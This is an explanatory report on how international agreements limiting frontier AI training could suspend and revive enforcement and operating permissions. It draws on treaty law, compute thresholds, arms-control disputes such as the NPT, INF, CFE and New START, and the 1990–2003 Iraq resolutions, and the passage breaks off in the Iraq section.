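# Conditional and revivable authorisations in international agreements on frontier AI

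## What it means to suspend and revive an authorisation

An international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would contain permissions as well as prohibitions. For example, it might ban very large training runs and permit its members to impose sanctions on a state that ignores the ban. Members can suspend such a permission instead of ending it permanently. A suspended permission still exists but has no effect for the time being, and members can write down what would revive it. Governments were arguing over such permissions long before AI, mostly in disputes about sanctions and the use of force.

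Suppose a dozen states have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, and one of them does so anyway. A clause in the agreement lets the others cut off its supply of chips, freeze its assets and, if that fails, disable the data centre. Before anyone goes that far, the state stops the project and lets inspectors in. The other members then suspend their permission to act. A year later, the data centre's electricity use climbs back to its old level. The government says the machines are running weather forecasts, but a neighbouring member's intelligence service believes the project has restarted.

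If the members wrote only that they "suspend" the permission, they could disagree in good faith about who may now act and who decides whether the permission is back in force. The neighbour could claim that it is, because the others suspended it only on the understanding that the project stayed closed. The suspected state could answer that one foreign intelligence service has no power to settle the matter. Another member might believe the intelligence and still hold that nobody may act before a new vote.

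If the members had terminated the permission, only a new act could create another, but a suspended permission still exists. Tariffs can be suspended in the same way. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on US goods by two months. If Beijing does nothing more, the natural reading is that the tariff applies again when the two months run out. That revival is triggered by a date, which nobody can dispute. In the case of the data centre, a breach would trigger the revival, and somebody would have to establish that the breach had occurred.

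### Two kinds of permission

An *enforcement authorisation* permits action against the offending state. It may come from the agreement itself or from a body such as the UN Security Council, and it may cover sanctions, seizure or force. An *operating permission* allows a state to do something the agreement otherwise restricts, such as carrying out a large training run or using monitored chips. A single agreement can contain both. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes training runs that need the approval of on-site inspectors and a right to act against anyone credibly suspected of building superintelligence.

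A breach suspends a state's permission to operate and revives the other members' suspended authorisation to take enforcement action against it. When the state returns to compliance, its permission to operate is revived and the enforcement authorisation is suspended again.

This matters most when the alarm is false. If an enforcement authorisation revives by mistake, the other members may impose sanctions on an innocent state or destroy its property. If an operating permission lapses by mistake, expensive chips stand idle until somebody clears up the error, which can cost a great deal of money, but the members can usually switch the machines back on. The case for letting operating permissions lapse automatically is therefore considerably stronger than the case for letting enforcement authorisations revive automatically, and an argument for the first does not carry over to the second.

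The effect of deadlock also depends on which decision requires a vote. A divided council protects a suspected state if members must vote before anyone may enforce the agreement, but if they must vote before a closed data centre may reopen, deadlock keeps it closed whether or not the state has done anything wrong.

### Event, finding and consequence

A revival clause has to specify what event can lead to revival, who determines that the event has happened, and what follows from that finding.

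The triggering event can be countable, such as a training run above a stated size, or it can require judgement, such as a "material breach". In treaty law, a material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Countable events are easier to prove but also easier to avoid, since a state can stay just below the threshold. A refusal to admit inspectors is a useful trigger because the other members can prove it without knowing what is happening inside the building.

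The agreement could let any single member, a technical inspectorate, a political council or a court make the finding. In the case above, the neighbour may well be right but unable to show its evidence without exposing its sources. Inspectors have more credibility but see only what the state lets them see. A council can weigh everything, but its members have their own interests, and the suspected state or one of its allies may have a seat.

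Under the simplest arrangement, automatic revival, the permission takes effect again once the competent body has made its finding, with no further decision. At the other extreme, the finding only gives the members a reason to take a new decision, and nothing revives until they take it. Snapback falls between the two. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which used this device, lifted sanctions return after a complaint unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Disputes arise when a text provides for a finding but does not specify its consequence. This happened in 2003, when the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq's breaches had revived a permission to use force dating from 1990, and other governments insisted on a new decision.

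The risk of automatic revival depends on which event triggers it, who determines that the event has occurred, and what the authorisation permits. If any member may declare that an ill-defined event has occurred, each member can in effect decide for itself whether to attack. Automatic revival is much less alarming if the trigger is a measured quantity, an inspectorate does the measuring, and the authorisation permits only a halt to chip deliveries. An objection to automatic revival that ignores the event and who determines it therefore groups together quite different clauses.

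### What the Security Council can authorise

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is hardly an armed attack on any ordinary reading, though a government that expected superintelligence to kill its whole population would probably argue that it is one. The other exception is force authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII.

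Before the fifteen-member Council can use its Chapter VII powers to impose sanctions or authorise force, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as a trade embargo, which all UN members must carry out. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. The drafters of the Charter expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal through standing agreements, but no state ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises willing governments to use force themselves. Disputes over revival arise because these governments can use that authorisation months or years later, when the Council may no longer be able to agree.

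A decision of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention by one of the five does not block it. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. MIRI notes that the United States and China lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. They are therefore the two states best able to break an AI agreement, and each can veto any Council authorisation against itself.

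The veto also protects the default set by the last resolution, so the outcome depends on which side needs votes for a new one. Any of the five permanent members can block the removal of sanctions that the Council permitted with no end date, or the renewal of sanctions it permitted for twelve months. The same applies to suspension. If the Council had suspended the permission in the data-centre case "until it decides otherwise", one permanent member friendly to the suspected state could have kept it suspended indefinitely. If the Council had suspended it only for as long as inspectors certified compliance, that member could not have stopped the permission from reviving when certification ended.

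The parties to an AI agreement probably could not avoid the Council merely by writing their own permission to use force. Article 103 gives Charter obligations, including the ban on force, priority over obligations under any other treaty. The parties might argue that each has consented in advance to action on its own territory, but that argument is contested and would not cover a state that never joined. Chapter VII, which MIRI cites as a precedent for explicitly legal military action, is a weaker precedent than it looks. It gives the decision to the Council as a body, while the MIRI draft lets individual signatories act and has a council of members review what they did. Sanctions raise fewer difficulties, since a state is largely free to stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise.

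### Why the drafts count computation and chips

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, and the total is the model's training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models. An inspector can also estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

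Chips also have the advantage of being physical objects that come from very few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to do so. Software has no such bottleneck, so MIRI proposes to control AI development mainly through hardware.

The MIRI draft would require monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was the first of about thirty models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Owners of a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility.

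Some arithmetic connects the two numbers. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen chips would therefore need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the forbidden total. Ten thousand chips would get there in just under three days. That is less than the five days that the MIRI draft gives a state to respond to an inquiry, so a permission that revives only after a debate and a vote could easily arrive when the run is over. The time pressure eases as the project grows. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the same ten thousand chips for more than nine months, long enough for even a slow council to meet.

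Compute is an imperfect yardstick. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given ability, so the thresholds have to come down over time, and a run that is lawful one year may be a breach the next. Power consumption seen from outside also does not reveal what the chips are computing, so the weather-forecast story in the data-centre case is hard to dismiss. The MIRI draft therefore requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify how it uses its chips, which means an operating permission can be withdrawn without proof of a breach.

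### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No binding international limit on the training of frontier AI appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that crosses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must test, report and reduce risks, but may continue training.

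China and the United States, the two leading powers, have got no further than talks. China's commerce ministry said their first dialogue on AI took place during trade consultations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange is due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other.

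So even this modest arrangement had no agreed triggering event. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A company would thus make the finding, and its government would pass it to the other side. The consequence would be a message, and nothing in the announcement permits either state to take any action against the other.

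Before the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that his remarks left open whether the incident channel was operational. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone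 would monitor compliance. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no content, timetable or method of applying them. The KJZZ, Straits Times and VOA accounts mention neither a separate November session of the Dialogue nor a working incident channel. On the published evidence, the results in November were an oral understanding about military decisions and a promise of more talks.

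Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in an enforceable agreement. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not drift into global governance. China's foreign ministry, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed further exchanges with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, hopes for a safety "pact" at the group's Manchester summit the following November. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, describes a plan whose form few people know and which would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

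## Treaty commitments suspended by one side: the legal rules and arms-control practice since 1969

If governments conclude a binding agreement on frontier AI without provisions for what happens after a breach, general international law would fill part of the gap. It has fairly detailed rules on who may suspend a treaty but very few on how a suspension ends. Arms control is probably the closest field in which governments have had to work under those rules, and four disputes over nuclear and conventional weapons give some idea of what to expect.

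### Who may suspend a treaty

The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in May 1969. Britain's foreign ministry publishes the full text (FCDO, 1980). The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and the Convention does not cover treaties made before it entered into force in 1980. Its rules on breach still matter in both cases because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats them as largely a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

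Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Convention, so an announcement alone has no legal effect. Article 57 provides the two simplest grounds, a clause in the treaty or the consent of all the parties. These are of little use in a dispute, because the four arms-control treaties discussed below allow withdrawal but have no suspension clause, and the state accused of a violation would have to consent. Governments therefore tend to rely on Article 60, which covers suspension after a material breach.

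On the wording of Article 60, whether a breach is "material" depends on the importance of the provision rather than the severity of the violation, so even a small violation of an essential provision can count. If the treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to "invoke" it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. Neither happens automatically, and the injured state may well prefer to keep a damaged treaty.

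With more parties, the answer depends on who wants to act. In the data-centre example, one of the dozen states has restarted a forbidden project. The other eleven may suspend the agreement, either towards the offender alone or for everybody, but only if all eleven agree, so one state friendly to the offender can prevent it. A party "specially affected" by the breach may also suspend the agreement between itself and the offender. The neighbour would probably claim this status, though it is hard to say who is specially affected by a model that people anywhere could use.

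Finally, if a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself. *Dynamics of Reciprocity in Disarmament Law* (Oshita, 2026) uses the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as an example. A state gives up nuclear weapons partly because its neighbours do the same, so if one of them secretly develops a bomb, every other member is less safe and may suspend the treaty. This rule would probably also apply to a ban on large training runs, since each government would hold back on the understanding that its rivals were doing so.

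A party to an AI treaty that relies on this ground suspends the treaty towards every member, including those that have complied. One secret training run could therefore let eleven other governments lawfully start their own. Oshita regards the threat of such a response as a safety net that deters cheating, and it may work against a state that breaks the rules to get ahead. But the threat makes little sense if the members signed because they considered large training runs dangerous whoever carries them out.

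The parties can avoid this, because any provision in the treaty itself about breach takes precedence over Article 60. An AI agreement could let members suspend chip deliveries or technical help to the offender while keeping the training ban in force for everyone else. Article 60 cannot replace an enforcement authorisation, however. It frees the other parties from their own promises but would not let them seize a shipment of chips or disable a data centre.

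### Notice, objection and resumption

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if nobody objects; otherwise the parties must seek a settlement by negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they have not reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation. The two sides have sixty days to appoint four conciliators, who have another sixty to choose a chairman, and the commission then has twelve months to issue a non-binding report. The whole process can take more than two years, and the Convention does not clearly settle whether the complaining state may stop performing its obligations in the meantime.

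These periods are far too long for AI. Ten thousand H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit in under three days and perform about thirty times that much computation in a ninety-day notice period. A government facing such a project would presumably plead special urgency, but it would judge its own case until a third party reviewed it.

Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach but behaves as if the treaty were still in good order may also lose the right to rely on that breach. A government that delays its response should therefore reserve its rights in writing. However, Article 65 lets a state that skipped the notification make it later, in reply to a complaint. A suspension can thus begin as a failure to perform, with the government giving its legal grounds only later.

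Article 68 lets a state revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect. The Convention has no rule for suspending a notice and resuming it later, an omission that became important in North Korea's case.

During a suspension, Article 72 releases the parties from performing the suspended provisions towards one another but leaves their other legal relations under the treaty unchanged. They must also refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. These rules imply that a suspended treaty may resume, but the Convention does not specify what event would restore it or which body would decide whether that event has occurred. If an offender stops its violation, the parties can still disagree about whether the treaty has resumed.

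### Countermeasures

A state can also respond to a breach by leaving the treaty in force and temporarily withholding something it owes the offending state. This would normally be unlawful, but the earlier breach justifies it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), adopted on 3 August. The articles are not a treaty, although courts and governments often rely on them. A draft report from July, International Law Commission (2001), contains the Commission's commentary.

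Under Article 49, a countermeasure may aim only to make the offending state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state may withhold performance only "for the time being", and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume performance later. The Commission modelled the requirement to keep resumption possible on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention. This requirement is not absolute, because some effects cannot be reversed. The commentary's example is a duty to notify others of an activity, since notice is worthless once the activity is over. An AI agreement would probably contain many duties of this sort, such as advance notice of a training run.

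Each injured state may decide for itself, at its own risk, that a breach has occurred, without waiting for a council to find one. If it is wrong, its countermeasure is itself a breach, and an honest mistake is no defence. This risk discourages careless accusations where a tribunal has jurisdiction and the losses are financial. It is a much weaker safeguard where no court can hear the case or where the mistaken measure destroyed something irreplaceable.

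Article 50 excludes the use of force, so bombing a suspected data centre could not qualify as a countermeasure, however serious the breach. A state must also keep meeting its obligations under any procedure for settling the dispute. In a case about the International Civil Aviation Organization, the ICJ reasoned that a suspension cannot also suspend such a procedure, because one purpose of the procedure is to test whether the suspension is valid. The drafters of an AI agreement would do well to extend that reasoning to inspections, because if a suspension also removes the inspectors, nobody can establish whether the grounds for it still exist.

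Under Article 51, the measure must also be proportionate. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted that the United States could suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a different size of aircraft in London, though it said it could judge proportionality only very roughly. In 1997 the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project by diverting the Danube, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

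Article 52 requires the injured state to demand compliance, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may first take urgent steps such as temporarily freezing assets. It must suspend the countermeasures without undue delay if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can issue binding decisions. The tribunal must already be established, and the UN Security Council does not count because it is a political body. The Commission reasoned that countermeasures are unnecessary when a court can order interim protection.

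This arrangement has an exception for bad faith. If the offender refuses to appear, ignores an interim order or rejects the final judgment, the Commission says the remedy of countermeasures "necessarily revives". The right revives automatically, and the injured state itself judges whether one of these events has occurred, but the stakes are limited because the revived right never includes the use of force.

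Under Article 53, countermeasures end permanently once the offending state has complied fully, including by making any reparation it owes. In the data-centre case, closing the project and admitting inspectors would end the breach but might not repair the harm. If the state later broke the agreement again, the second breach would give the others a new right to respond, so they would not need to revive the old one. Revival is mainly a problem for permissions that a body has granted for a particular crisis.

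States can agree on stricter rules. For example, a member of the World Trade Organization needs authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it may suspend trade concessions in retaliation. An AI agreement could require similar authorisation before members cut off chips they had promised to supply. A state that has made no such promise can usually refuse to sell chips without authorisation, even if no other state has committed a breach.

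### North Korea's suspended withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing a military exercise it called threatening and an alleged lack of objectivity among inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

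North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to take effect on 12 June 1993. The day before, in a joint statement with the United States, North Korea announced that it had "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" its departure, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993). It remained a member because it had suspended its exit, not its duties under the treaty. The statement set no end date and named no event that would revive the withdrawal, leaving North Korea alone to decide how long the suspension was necessary.

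North Korea kept this option for nine and a half years. After Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium, the United States and its partners stopped deliveries of fuel oil in December 2002. North Korea declared that it would restart its nuclear facilities, removed the IAEA's cameras and seals, and expelled three inspectors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* (2023). On 10 January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, on the grounds that the United States had abandoned its 1993 commitments (the text is in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*). North Korea thus chose the triggering event, decided that it had occurred and put the withdrawal into effect in a single statement.

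North Korea also claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice, because the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* gives 11 January 2003 as the resulting date of withdrawal. This argument depends on whether a state can pause a notice period and later resume it. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking a notice, and a state that has revoked one presumably has to begin again. Commentators also disagree about what North Korea did in 1993. Bunn and Timerbaev write that it retracted the notice and later reinstated it, while the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI refers to a "moratorium" that North Korea revoked.

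Article X also requires a statement of the events that justify withdrawal, so that other governments know what they are dealing with. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) describes North Korea's complaints in 2003 that the United States had singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack and threatened it with a blockade. These were different events from those of 1993, so even if the old notice still had legal effect, it did not give the reasons for the 2003 withdrawal.

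On the day of the announcement, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said that withdrawal could take effect only after three months. Kirgis was less sure, because he read the notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition of valid withdrawal. On that reading, North Korea might have left at once and owed only reparation to anyone harmed by the short notice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes a "generally held view" that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement, but notes that the NPT's members have issued no statement to that effect.

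The Security Council did not settle the question. *NPT Withdrawal*, an Arms Control Association article by two arms-control lawyers, notes that the revived notice left the Council only one day before North Korea's departure, and that the Council did nothing. On 10 April, China and Russia blocked a US-led attempt to agree a Council statement, according to the Acronym Institute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal and that some states, including the United States, consider North Korea to be violating the treaty.

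This uncertainty mattered in practice because North Korea's inspection agreement remained in force only while the country belonged to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, the inspectors lost their legal access. Kirgis notes that, barring a veto, the Security Council could have treated the situation as a threat to the peace even if the withdrawal was lawful.

North Korea's membership never returned to normal. In September 2005 it promised to rejoin the NPT at an early date, but in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The suspension still benefited the other side because it kept the treaty formally in force and helped make possible a 1994 agreement. Under that agreement, inspectors monitored a freeze of North Korea's plutonium facilities, although enrichment work continued elsewhere.

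An AI agreement could easily prevent a repeat by providing that a suspended notice of withdrawal lapses and that a state which still wants to leave must give full notice again. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Without the lapse rule, a state could serve all but one day of the four months, save the last day for later, and give its rivals no time to respond.

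### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members agreed on an updated version in 1999, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. On 14 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia to suspend the original treaty from 12 December. Russia then stopped exchanging data and receiving inspectors.

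The CFE treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia gave the notice required for withdrawal but only suspended its participation. Its strongest ground under the Vienna Convention was probably a fundamental change of circumstances, since several countries from the eastern group had joined NATO and the balance between the two blocs no longer existed. Article 62 permits suspension on that ground, but only if the change was unforeseen, concerned an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. NATO members rejected the suspension and called on Russia to return.

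The United States and its allies kept performing the treaty towards Russia for nearly four years. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out certain obligations towards Russia, and its allies did the same. They continued to apply the treaty among themselves. Washington offered to resume full implementation if Russia did, which gave the American measure a clear condition for ending. Russia's suspension had no condition for ending except Moscow's satisfaction with a new arrangement.

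Russia never resumed implementing the treaty. It left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015, gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and ceased to be a party on 7 November 2023. Its open-ended suspension had lasted sixteen years, during which the treaty's limits formally remained in place but Russia applied none of them. NATO members responded to the withdrawal with their own open-ended suspension, to last as long as necessary. The United States justified its decision by the changed circumstances after Russia's withdrawal and its invasion of Ukraine, in terms close to those of Article 62.

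### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. On 4 December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to comply. Russia maintained that the missile, the 9M729, had a range of only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Neither government accepted the other's finding, and the treaty's joint commission could not impose a binding one.

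On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin announced a matching suspension the same day. Withdrawal alone would have left the United States bound by the treaty's missile ban until August, but the suspension let it stop observing the ban immediately. The suspension was also reversible, since the United States would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had destroyed its disputed missiles and their launchers. Russia did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

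In March 2019 the Pentagon said that it had begun making components for its own ground-launched missiles, work that the treaty would have forbidden before 2 February. It tested such a missile on 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended. The case against the component work is not especially strong. It rests on Article 72, which arguably required both governments to avoid preparations that made a return to the treaty less likely. But components can be scrapped if the parties reach an agreement, and a suspension that kept every prohibition in place would not release either party from its obligations.

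The ban on intermediate-range missiles never came back into force. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but in August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise. Russia had made this political commitment alone and needed no one else's agreement to end it.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In 2021 the two governments extended it by the full five years it allowed. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in January 2023 the United States accused Russia of unlawfully refusing to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. As Finke notes, Russia alleged that the United States had failed to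 comply. Russia objected in particular to how the United States had converted bombers and submarine launchers so that they no longer counted towards the limits. It still promised to respect the numerical limits.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and considered Russia still bound to perform in full. In response, it stopped providing regular data on its forces in March. In June it stopped notifying Russia of the location and status of its missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures and said it would lift them when Russia complied. This was close to the model in the International Law Commission's articles. The United States could resume sending data at any time, although late reports of where missiles had been would not have been very useful.

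The countermeasures did not persuade Russia to end its suspension. Both governments said they still respected the central limits, but neither could inspect the other's warheads, so confidence in the numbers declined as time passed since the last inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty's expiry if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not formally accept the offer, and when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called for a new and better one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, which left the two countries, at most, restraining themselves in parallel without inspections.

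The suspended provisions therefore expired without taking effect again, and neither side had to act, because the treaty's term kept running while Russia was not performing it. The same could happen under an AI agreement. Finke proposes an initial term of five years, which the parties may then agree to extend by two. A government that suspended its participation in the fourth year could wait for the term to end, unless the agreement added the lost time to it.

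None of the four disputes ended with the suspended commitment restored. Governments turned to suspension when relations were already bad, and some had probably decided to leave, so these outcomes do not show that suspension destroys treaties. In every case, the state that suspended its participation, or its withdrawal, also claimed the right to judge when the suspension should end, and no independent body could overrule that judgment. A government that wanted to return had no agreed procedure for proving that the conditions were right.

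### A model cannot be untrained

Much of what states do while an arms-control treaty is suspended can be physically reversed. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty while inspectors watched. If either side had built a few dozen more during a suspension, it could have destroyed those as well. Nuclear tests are harder to reverse, because a government keeps what it has learned from them.

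AI training has this second problem in a severe form. When the suspension ends, the chips can return to a monitored building, but a model trained in the meantime still exists. The model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Its developer can delete a copy in front of an inspector but can hardly prove that no other copy exists. By then the developer may also have used the model to write software, produce training data for a successor or improve its methods.

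A court could reasonably decide either way on whether Article 72 would forbid training such a model. The argument for a prohibition is that the other parties agreed to limit training when nobody had a model of that size. If one party gains a lasting lead during the suspension, the rest may refuse to resume on the old terms, so the training run obstructs resumption. The argument against is that the treaty could still restart the next day and forbid every later run. Suspending a training ban also has to permit some training that the ban would otherwise forbid, or the suspension would have no effect. On the ordinary meaning of Article 72, dismantling monitoring equipment looks like a clearer violation than training a model.

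The rule would also apply to the victim of a breach. Suppose one member secretly trains a forbidden model and a rival lawfully suspends the agreement in response. If the rival then trains its own, perhaps for defence, two such models will exist when the agreement resumes. Each government can sincerely claim that it needs to keep its model as long as the other keeps its own.

An AI agreement could limit what its members may suspend. It might let them suspend chip sales, technical assistance or the exchange of certain data, all of which they can restart, but keep the training ban and the inspectors' access in force. If it allowed training during a suspension, it could require developers to register each model and store its weights under joint control until the parties agree what to do with it. This rule would depend on effective inspections, since a government that hid a training run could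 also hide the weights.

Enforcement can be just as irreversible. Members can lift a mistaken embargo and pay compensation, but they cannot bring back anyone killed in an attack on a data centre. An agreement that suspends and revives permissions would therefore need a separate rule for irreversible acts, requiring stronger evidence and a new decision before anyone carries them out.

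## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: did a breach revive the authorisation to use force?

The dispute over Iraq, unlike the arms-control disputes, concerned permission to act against another state. The UN Security Council gave a coalition of governments this permission in 1990, for a war that ended in 1991. In March 2003 the United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the permission and that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived it, and they invaded without a new vote. Most of the argument is about the wording of four resolutions.

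### The permission and the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day in resolution 660. On 29 November, the Council passed *Resolution 678 (1990)* by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. The resolution allowed states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the customary diplomatic phrase for military force. They could do so to uphold resolution 660 "and all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace and security "in the area". The permission would take effect unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991, a delay the Council called "one final opportunity".

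Resolution 678 required no further decision once the deadline had passed. It also did not say who would determine whether Iraq had complied, but this hardly mattered, because anyone could see whether the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait. The bombing began on 17 January, and by the end of February the coalition had driven Iraq out and suspended its offensive.

*Security Council resolution 686 (1991)*, of 2 March, set the terms for a provisional halt to the fighting. Iraq had to renounce its annexation of Kuwait, release prisoners, begin to return stolen property and help to locate mines. The Council recognised that the authorisation to use force in resolution 678 would "remain valid" during the period Iraq needed to meet these demands.

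A month later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)*. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors. A formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially notified the UN that it accepted these terms. Iraq did so, and in April the Council's President informed Iraq that it had met the condition and the ceasefire was in effect.

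Resolution 687 does not specify whether the permission to use force had ended, was suspended or continued. Its first paragraph affirmed all earlier resolutions, including 678, "except as expressly changed below" to achieve the new resolution's goals, "including a formal cease-fire". Supporters of revival can point out that the Council affirmed resolution 678 and never expressly ended the permission. Opponents can answer that a formal ceasefire is an express change to a permission to fight. In the last paragraph, the Council decided to take "such further steps as may be required", which suggests that it expected to handle violations itself but does not quite exclude action by others.

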